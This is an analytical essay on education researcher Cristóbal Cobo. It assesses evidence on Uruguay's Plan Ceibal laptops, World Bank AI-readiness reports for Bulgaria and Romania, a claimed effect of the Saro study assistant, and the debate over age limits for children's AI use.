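The researchers used this difference to estimate the effect, in what economists call a difference-in-differences design. They did not simply compare the scores of pupils who got laptops early and late, because those groups might have differed from the start. They compared how much each group's scores had changed. The government had decided the order of delivery by geography and not by school results, which makes the comparison fairer. In simplified form, their preferred model was:

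score = β × years with a laptop + home circumstances + pupil + year + (Montevideo × year) + error

They wanted to estimate β, the change in score for each year with a laptop. The "pupil" term removes anything about a child that stays the same, such as a general talent for mathematics. The "year" term removes changes that affected everyone. The Montevideo term allows scores in the capital to change differently from scores elsewhere. This mattered because the capital got its laptops last, so anything else that changed there could be mistaken for an effect of having had a laptop for less time.

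The results depended heavily on how the researchers treated Montevideo. The table gives their estimates of β in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All schools, same path everywhere | 0.03 (0.05) | 0.16 (0.06) |
| All schools, separate path for Montevideo | −0.07 (0.11) | 0.04 (0.10) |
| Montevideo left out | 0.06 (0.08) | 0.15 (0.10) |

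Only the mathematics result in the first row is statistically significant. A gain of 0.16 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. De Melo and colleagues did not trust this figure because they had evidence that Montevideo was changing in other ways. For example, the share of inexperienced teachers there had fallen by about five percentage points relative to the rest of the country. When they allowed for a separate trend in Montevideo, the effect on mathematics was no longer significant, and they concluded that the programme had no impact on either subject.

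That conclusion is a little too firm for mathematics. In the preferred model, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.23, which includes both zero and the gain in the first row. The change in teachers' experience does not explain that gain, because more experienced teachers should have helped Montevideo's pupils and made the laptops look less effective. But when the researchers analysed school averages, allowing for Montevideo's separate path, the estimate for mathematics was slightly negative. On the whole, the study is fair evidence against a large benefit in the first two years, but a small one remains possible.

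They also had a plausible explanation. Training was optional for most teachers, and many schools did not use the laptops in class every day. Head teachers at 83% of schools reported that fewer than half the pupils could get online at the same time. When pupils did use the laptops in class, 68% said their most frequent activity was searching for information on the internet. There is little reason to expect such searches to improve arithmetic.

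Although its authors held university posts, the evaluation was not fully independent. Plan Ceibal's organisation supplied the delivery records and, with the education authority, helped pay for the study. The funding hardly weakens the result, since a sponsor would normally hope for a better one.

Two years may also have been too short. The economics paper *Technology and Educational Choices* (2024) points out that children make more of their own decisions about education as they grow up, and that they may get better at using a computer the longer they have one.

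### Cobo's answer

Cobo does not seem to have replied to this finding directly. In their chapter, he and Pablo Rivera Vargas, a Barcelona researcher who had spent three months at the foundation, cite a 2017 work by de Melo, Machado and Miranda for figures on access to computers and the internet, but do not mention those three researchers' finding on test scores. They conclude that Plan Ceibal has had an effect on social equity and, "progressively", on educational results.

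Rivera Vargas and Cobo's best evidence for the second claim concerns PAM, a mathematics platform that Plan Ceibal bought from the German company Bettermarks. It has more than 100,000 activities and adjusts their difficulty to how the pupil is doing. Rivera Vargas and Cobo cite a study by Perera and Aboal of 2,143 pupils in 237 schools, who were tested in 2013 and again in 2016. Perera and Aboal found that PAM raised mathematics scores, with a larger effect for poorer children.

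This finding and the earlier one could well both be right. De Melo and colleagues studied the effect of having a laptop, which pupils mostly used for searching, whereas Perera and Aboal studied a program that makes pupils practise mathematics. But Rivera Vargas and Cobo don't give the size of PAM's effect or explain how Perera and Aboal dealt with the possibility that keener teachers were more likely to use the platform.

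They also describe Ceibal en Inglés, which began because primary schools did not have enough English teachers. Once a week a teacher elsewhere in Uruguay or abroad gives a lesson by video, and the regular class teacher leads two more. The scheme was reaching about 80,000 children, compared with 32,000 in conventional English classes. They report that 80% of pupils left primary school with at least A2, the second-lowest level on the European scale. The figure has no comparison group, but many of these schools had no English teacher at all, so the scheme could be worthwhile even if video lessons are less effective than a teacher in the room.

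De Melo and colleagues' result should not have surprised Cobo, who had concluded in 2009 that having access to computers and using them did not guarantee higher achievement. He had also asked whether researchers were measuring the wrong outcomes. He and Rivera Vargas similarly end their chapter by saying that people should judge a digital education policy by the chances it offers to acquire new skills, and not only by the devices it provides. That standard is reasonable, but improving the quality of education was one of Plan Ceibal's stated aims, and reading and mathematics are surely part of that.

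### *La innovación pendiente* and *Acepto las condiciones*

Cobo published two books during his years at the foundation, including *La innovación pendiente* (roughly "the innovation still to come"; Penguin Random House, 2016). Uruguay had already given out its laptops by then, and in their chapter he and Rivera Vargas describe how Plan Ceibal moved from supplying equipment to helping teachers change how they taught.

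He used the word again in *Nuevos alfabetismos, viejos problemas* (Cobo Romaní, 2018), an article whose subtitle mentions the "asignaturas pendientes" of education in a new world of work. In Spanish, an *asignatura pendiente* is a course that a student has failed and still has to pass.

Santillana, a large publisher of Spanish-language schoolbooks, published *Acepto las condiciones* in 2019, the year Cobo left for the World Bank. The title means "I accept the terms and conditions," which people click when they sign up for an online service, usually without reading the terms. The subtitle refers to the "uses and abuses" of digital technologies. Ten years earlier, at SKOPE, Cobo had mainly asked whether schools were getting enough out of computers.

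## What has he done and argued at the World Bank?

Since 2019, Cobo has worked in the education department of the World Bank, which lends to the governments of poor and middle-income countries and advises them on policy. TecPrize, a competition at Tecnológico de Monterrey, describes him as a core member of the Bank's global edtech team. He now focuses on AI and digital skills in the team for Europe and Central Asia, according to his OECD speaker profile, *Cristobal Cobo*.

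As a Senior Education Specialist at the World Bank, Cobo advises ministries, supervises studies of their school systems and brings officials from different countries together. According to WISE, he has advised more than twenty governments. In June 2025 he gave a keynote at a two-day workshop in Vienna for officials, teachers and companies from over a dozen countries. The World Bank's *AI in Schools* (2025) reports that the countries shared many challenges, but some were much further along with AI in schools than others. Moldova was still laying the groundwork with a plan for digital education, while Uzbekistan had already tried adaptive learning software, which adjusts tasks to each pupil, in 10,200 schools. Cobo asked the countries to train teachers, base policy on evidence and agree on common principles, saying that "it makes little sense to work in isolation."

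His biographies are out of date on his books. The latest book listed in his World Bank profile is *Acepto las condiciones* (2019), while his WISE biography also lists *The New Digital Education Policy Landscape* (Routledge, 2023). Both put his total at four books, which he had already reached by 2019.

At the Bank, Cobo mostly writes with colleagues. *AI Revolution in Education* (Molina, Cobo and colleagues, 2024) is a brief on AI in Latin American education, which the Bank issued under English and Spanish titles. Saavedra, Cobo and colleagues call technological progress "a wave we need to ride" in *Educating for the present and the future*, an undated article on the Bank's blog, and argue that technology can amplify the work of well-trained and dedicated teachers.

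If technology amplifies good teaching, it should help schools that already have good teachers the most, which could widen the gap between them and other schools. In 2026, Cobo and his colleagues made a similar argument about pupils.

### The Education AI Readiness Assessment

The Bank uses its Education AI Readiness Assessment to judge whether a country's schools can make good use of AI. It covers policy, equipment, staff and curriculum, from the ministry down to the classroom. The assessors list the AI tools that pupils, teachers and head teachers use, and look for obstacles such as poor connections or a lack of training. They then place the country on a four-stage scale and recommend what to do next. According to the World Bank's *Building Digital Skills-to-Jobs Pathways for Citizens, Teachers, and Students* (2026), the Bank mapped more than 20 tools in Bulgaria in 2025 and was repeating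 the exercise in Romania and Türkiye by April 2026.

Cobo is a named author of the Bulgarian and Romanian reports, but a consultant prepared the text of each under the guidance of Cobo and other Bank staff. The reports are therefore better evidence of the kind of work he supervises than of his personal opinions. Both carry the Bank's standard notice that the findings do not necessarily reflect its views.

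Spasova, Muñoz-Nájar and colleagues (2025), in *Изкуствен интелект в българското училищно образование* ("Artificial intelligence in Bulgarian school education"), interviewed education experts and senior officials between April and June 2025 and reviewed existing data and research. They found keen teachers, an active edtech market and a ministry that had already issued AI guidelines. But coordination between institutions was weak, nobody had secured long-term funding, and pupils in rural and marginalised communities had worse equipment and weaker digital skills. They recommended a national roadmap for AI in education, stable funding, much more teacher training and measures to include disadvantaged pupils.

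*Artificial Intelligence in Romania's Pre University Education* (Chiran, Sava and Cobo, 2026) places Romania at an "emergent" stage. According to the paper, pupils and teachers had taken up AI largely on their own, while the ministry was still preparing its guidance on ethical use. Charities and companies had filled the gap with training and software. Schools were experimenting with different tools, but little of what they learned reached anyone else.

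The Romanian study draws on interviews with 21 people: seven from AI and edtech companies, seven from non-governmental organisations, five officials, one representative of a national AI hub and one rural head teacher. Chiran and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed no teachers or students. They base their description of Romanian students as "early and enthusiastic adopters" on documents and on what other people told them, including people who supply the tools. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence about policy and the market than about what happens in lessons.

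Bulgaria now has a second assessment, which the education ministry commissioned and the country's association of software companies produced, according to BTA's *Bulgarian Software Association Report Looks at Schools' Readiness for AI* (2026). Software companies also have an interest in the findings.

The lists of AI tools are also rather generous. Spasova and colleagues' table of tools for Bulgarian pupils includes a centre that runs robotics workshops and a website that matches children with private tutors. Chiran and colleagues include Minecraft Education, a classroom version of the building game. Some of these products may have AI features, but a count of AI tools that includes them is a poor measure of how much AI pupils use.

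### "AI is not skill-neutral"

Cobo's fullest recent statement with colleagues on AI in schools is *The AI skills divide in Europe and Central Asia*, a World Bank blog article of 23 June 2026. He wrote it with Ciro Avitabile, Rita Almeida and Alberto Munoz-Najar, who also work on education at the Bank. The article draws on the assessments in all three countries.

Their main claim is that AI "is not skill-neutral". It helps people who can use it critically and may leave others further behind. Suppose two pupils ask a chatbot to solve an equation. One knows enough algebra to follow the steps and question a mistake, so she gets something like a tutor. The other copies the answer and misses the practice. If this happens every week, the gap between them will be wider by the end of the year, even though they used the same software.

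The four authors think that teachers largely determine which of these happens. A well-prepared teacher can set tasks that require pupils to question what the chatbot produces, but without such a teacher the same tool can encourage shallow learning or cheating. They add that national exams in all three countries rarely test critical thinking or the ability to judge information, so schools have little reason to teach them. Cobo had made a similar complaint about exams when he wrote about invisible learning.

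This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper cites a forthcoming work by Oakley and others for the claim that stronger students use AI better. It also reports that the same patterns appeared in all three countries, but interviews and policy documents, the main material for the Bulgarian and Romanian reports, can't show that AI has widened a gap in learning. To show that, researchers would have to give AI to some pupils at random and not to others, then check whether the pupils who started out ahead gained more.

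However, in a study from Uruguay that Cobo himself has cited, the adaptive mathematics platform PAM seems to have helped poorer children most. Pupils have to do PAM's exercises themselves, whereas a chatbot will do an exercise for anyone who asks. The skills divide may therefore depend less on AI in general than on whether a program leaves the thinking to the pupil.

### Where the figures come from

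Spasova and colleagues cite a survey of 1,463 Bulgarian teachers, carried out by other researchers, in which over 70 percent were aware of AI tools and around half had tried them. Teachers mostly used AI to plan lessons, produce materials and write tests, and those under 40 used it most. The sample is a decent size, but Spasova and colleagues do not explain how it was chosen. If teachers volunteered, those with an interest in AI were probably more likely to answer. Teachers can also be aware of ChatGPT without knowing much about it.

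Türkiye has trained more than 157,000 educators through its online teacher network. Romania has trained 82,796 through a course called Digital Pedagogy, and 59,449 of them had received certificates, according to Chiran and colleagues. The course took 84 hours, 48 of them practical, and covered digital teaching in general. AI was only one topic in the sixth module, though some AI tools came up elsewhere. The training figures for both countries count attendance and don't show whether teachers changed how they teach. The four authors say that AI training is often too theoretical.

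The weakest figure in the article is about Saro, a Romanian assistant that sends students reminders and encouragement over WhatsApp and helps them plan. According to the article, Romanian students use such assistants to prepare for the Baccalaureate, the school-leaving exam, "boosting homework completion rates by 28%".

The 28% figure comes from Digital Nation, which developed Saro. Fodor reported the original claim in *AI-powered assistant to be implemented in Romanian schools, universities*. Digital Nation had tried Saro with 1,900 "young people and adults" in a programme called Generația Tech, and those who interacted with it completed 28% more assignments than those who did not. A pilot with about 1,200 students and school pupils was still to come. Stan (2025), in *AI assistant designed to interact with students*, covered the launch that April at the Bucharest University of Economic Studies,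 where a vice-rector hoped that Saro could spread to other universities and even to primary schools. Baccalaureate candidates may well use Saro now, but the 28% figure describes assignments in Generația Tech, not their homework.

It also doesn't prove that Saro caused the difference. There is no sign that Digital Nation chose Saro's users at random, and people who reply to a study assistant are probably keener to begin with. Suppose Saro has no effect, and keen participants finish 64 out of 100 assignments while the others finish 50. If only the keen ones talk to Saro, its users will still complete 28% more assignments than the others.

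Chiran and colleagues mention the pilot and its 1,900 participants, but their claim that Saro "has been shown to increase" homework completion is too strong. They also thank a co-founder of Digital Nation for supporting the report. The blog article later repeated the figure without the pilot, mentioning only the exam candidates.

The Bank has better evidence about AI from a pilot in Nigeria that was not Cobo's work. The pilot randomly assigned students to a six-week AI programme in June and July 2024, then gave them a pen-and-paper test. *From chalkboards to chatbots* reports that students in the programme did significantly better in English, digital skills and knowledge of AI than those outside it. Six weeks is short, and the gain in AI knowledge is unsurprising, but the English result is much harder to explain away than the Saro figure.

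### The advice to governments

In the World Bank article, the authors argue that governments should shift spending towards skills and reduce inequalities in skills and in access to technology. They want schools to teach AI literacy across the curriculum, and teachers to get continuous, practical training before and after they qualify. They also want curricula and exams to measure critical thinking and pupils' ability to act for themselves.

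They add that governments should pay for randomised trials, or something equally rigorous, before introducing a tool nationally, and should work with companies in structured partnerships so that teaching needs come before sales. They suggest Türkiye's ETKİM hub, where officials, companies and educators design products together, as a possible model. They conclude that AI is "a very expensive gamble" without the capacity to monitor what it does in classrooms.

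The call for trials is the best part of the advice, but the authors' own Saro figure would not meet that standard. They also warn of an "illusion of learning", in which students produce answers without understanding them. Homework completion rates can't detect this, because a pupil can complete every assignment by copying answers from a chatbot.

Trials take time, though, and the authors also say that the speed of action is decisive. A product could change completely before a ministry gets the results of its trial. The ministry could reduce this risk by testing teaching methods, such as making pupils attempt a problem before they see any help, because these should outlast any particular model. It could also train teachers without waiting for a trial of every new chatbot.

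### What he writes on his own

Cobo is more sceptical when he writes alone. *Cartografías en borrador* ("Draft maps") (Cobo, 2025), an essay for a magazine of the schoolbook publisher Santillana, raises a doubt about each of ten common claims about AI in education. He thinks that knowledge of the subject is still rough, with few good long-term studies, and that governments sometimes rush to turn scattered case studies into policy. He therefore wants decisions that suit the local situation and that schools can reverse.

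Cobo is sceptical that AI will revolutionise teaching, because people once said the same about educational radio, instructional television and MOOCs, and schools absorbed all three without changing much. He doubts that AI will free teachers from routine work to become creative mentors, and says it could turn them into passive operators of a commercial platform, with less say over how they teach. He rejects efficiency as a goal for education, because careful thinking is slow and pupils need room to make mistakes.

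His most specific objection is to personalised learning. Adaptive software uses a pupil's past answers to estimate what she can do and choose her next task. Cobo worries that such predictions will hold pupils to the path the software predicts for them. If the software underestimates a girl after a bad week, it may give her easier exercises, which leave her fewer chances to show what she can do. Designers can limit this by including a harder task now and then, and the gains that researchers reported for PAM suggest that adaptive practice can work well in mathematics. But average scores would not show how many pupils the software had held back.

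Other doubts concern fairness and responsibility. Free versions of AI products often let people try a service but not use it in depth, so they do little for poor pupils. The leading models learned mostly from English and other Western texts, so they may bring in ideas and ways of speaking that do not fit local classrooms. Cobo also asks who will be responsible when a machine marks a pupil unfairly. He wants people who write with AI to be open about how they used it.

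The ninth claim is that schools will inevitably adopt AI. Cobo answers that adoption is a political decision and that leaving AI out must always remain possible. This is quite different from the "wave we need to ride" in the article he wrote with Saavedra. It also fits poorly with a readiness scale on which a country advances by integrating more AI and has no obvious place if it decides against it. The two positions are compatible, since an adviser can help a ministry use AI well and still believe it should be free to refuse. But a minister who read only the Romanian report would learn a lot about adopting AI and little about the option of declining it.

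The essay is a list of reasons for caution, with almost no studies to support them. Cobo says he is not rejecting AI on principle. In February 2026 he discussed its effects on thinking, language and emotion on the WISE On Air podcast, in *Are We Learning or Just Outsourcing Thinking?*, which also covered AI tutors in places with few resources.

### Should there be an age limit?

In October 2026 the Spanish newspaper *La Voz de Galicia* published an interview with Cobo. Pérez Vilar (2026), in *Con los niños se podría empezar por hablarles de la inteligencia artificial*, quotes him suggesting that adults could start by talking to children about AI without letting them use it. He thinks gradual introduction, with training, could make children more critical users. Pérez Vilar adds, in her own words, that he does not favour strict age limits on access to technology.

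Children can learn that chatbots make mistakes before they have an account with one. A teacher can put a chatbot's wrong answer on the board and ask the class to find the error. This approach also fits Cobo's earlier view that growing up with computers does not make anyone good at judging information. But without an age limit, each school or family has to decide when a child is ready to move from talking about chatbots to using them.

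There are good reasons to be stricter. *Una nueva dirección para las y los estudiantes* (2026), which summarises a year-long study by Brookings, the Washington policy institute, concludes that on the current path generative AI's potential risks to students outweigh its benefits, but that it is not too late to change course. Wayne Holmes of University College London told a conference in Santiago in September 2025 that there was no robust evidence that AI in education was effective or safe, and none about its long-term effects on students. He feared that well-off children would have human teachers while poorer children got inferior automated systems. Neither is an argument for a particular age, and Holmes wanted regulation that protects children without bans, according to Fundación País Digital's *XIII versión Summit País Digital 2025* (2025).

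The best case for a fixed limit may come from figures another speaker gave at the same conference. Cyntia Soto of the phone company Claro Chile said that 71% of children could install an app, but only 32% felt able to tell whether information online was true. Only 47% of homes had definite rules about devices. A gradual introduction needs an adult to guide it, and many children do not seem to have one. An age limit would give those children some protection if companies enforced it. Soto concluded that prohibition was not the answer, but her employer sells data plans and would be unlikely to support one.

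But an age limit treats all children of the same age alike, and many children would get around it. A child who first uses a chatbot in secret has nobody to explain its mistakes. Cobo's essay also allows for caution without a general ban, since a school could leave AI out if it thinks its pupils are too young.

Romania partly follows the order Cobo suggests. It offers an optional course on machine learning in the last two years of secondary school, and Chiran and colleagues interpret its approach as an attempt to make sure pupils master the basics before they use more complex AI tools. However, the curriculum doesn't control what younger pupils do on their phones, and many Romanian students already use AI for their homework.
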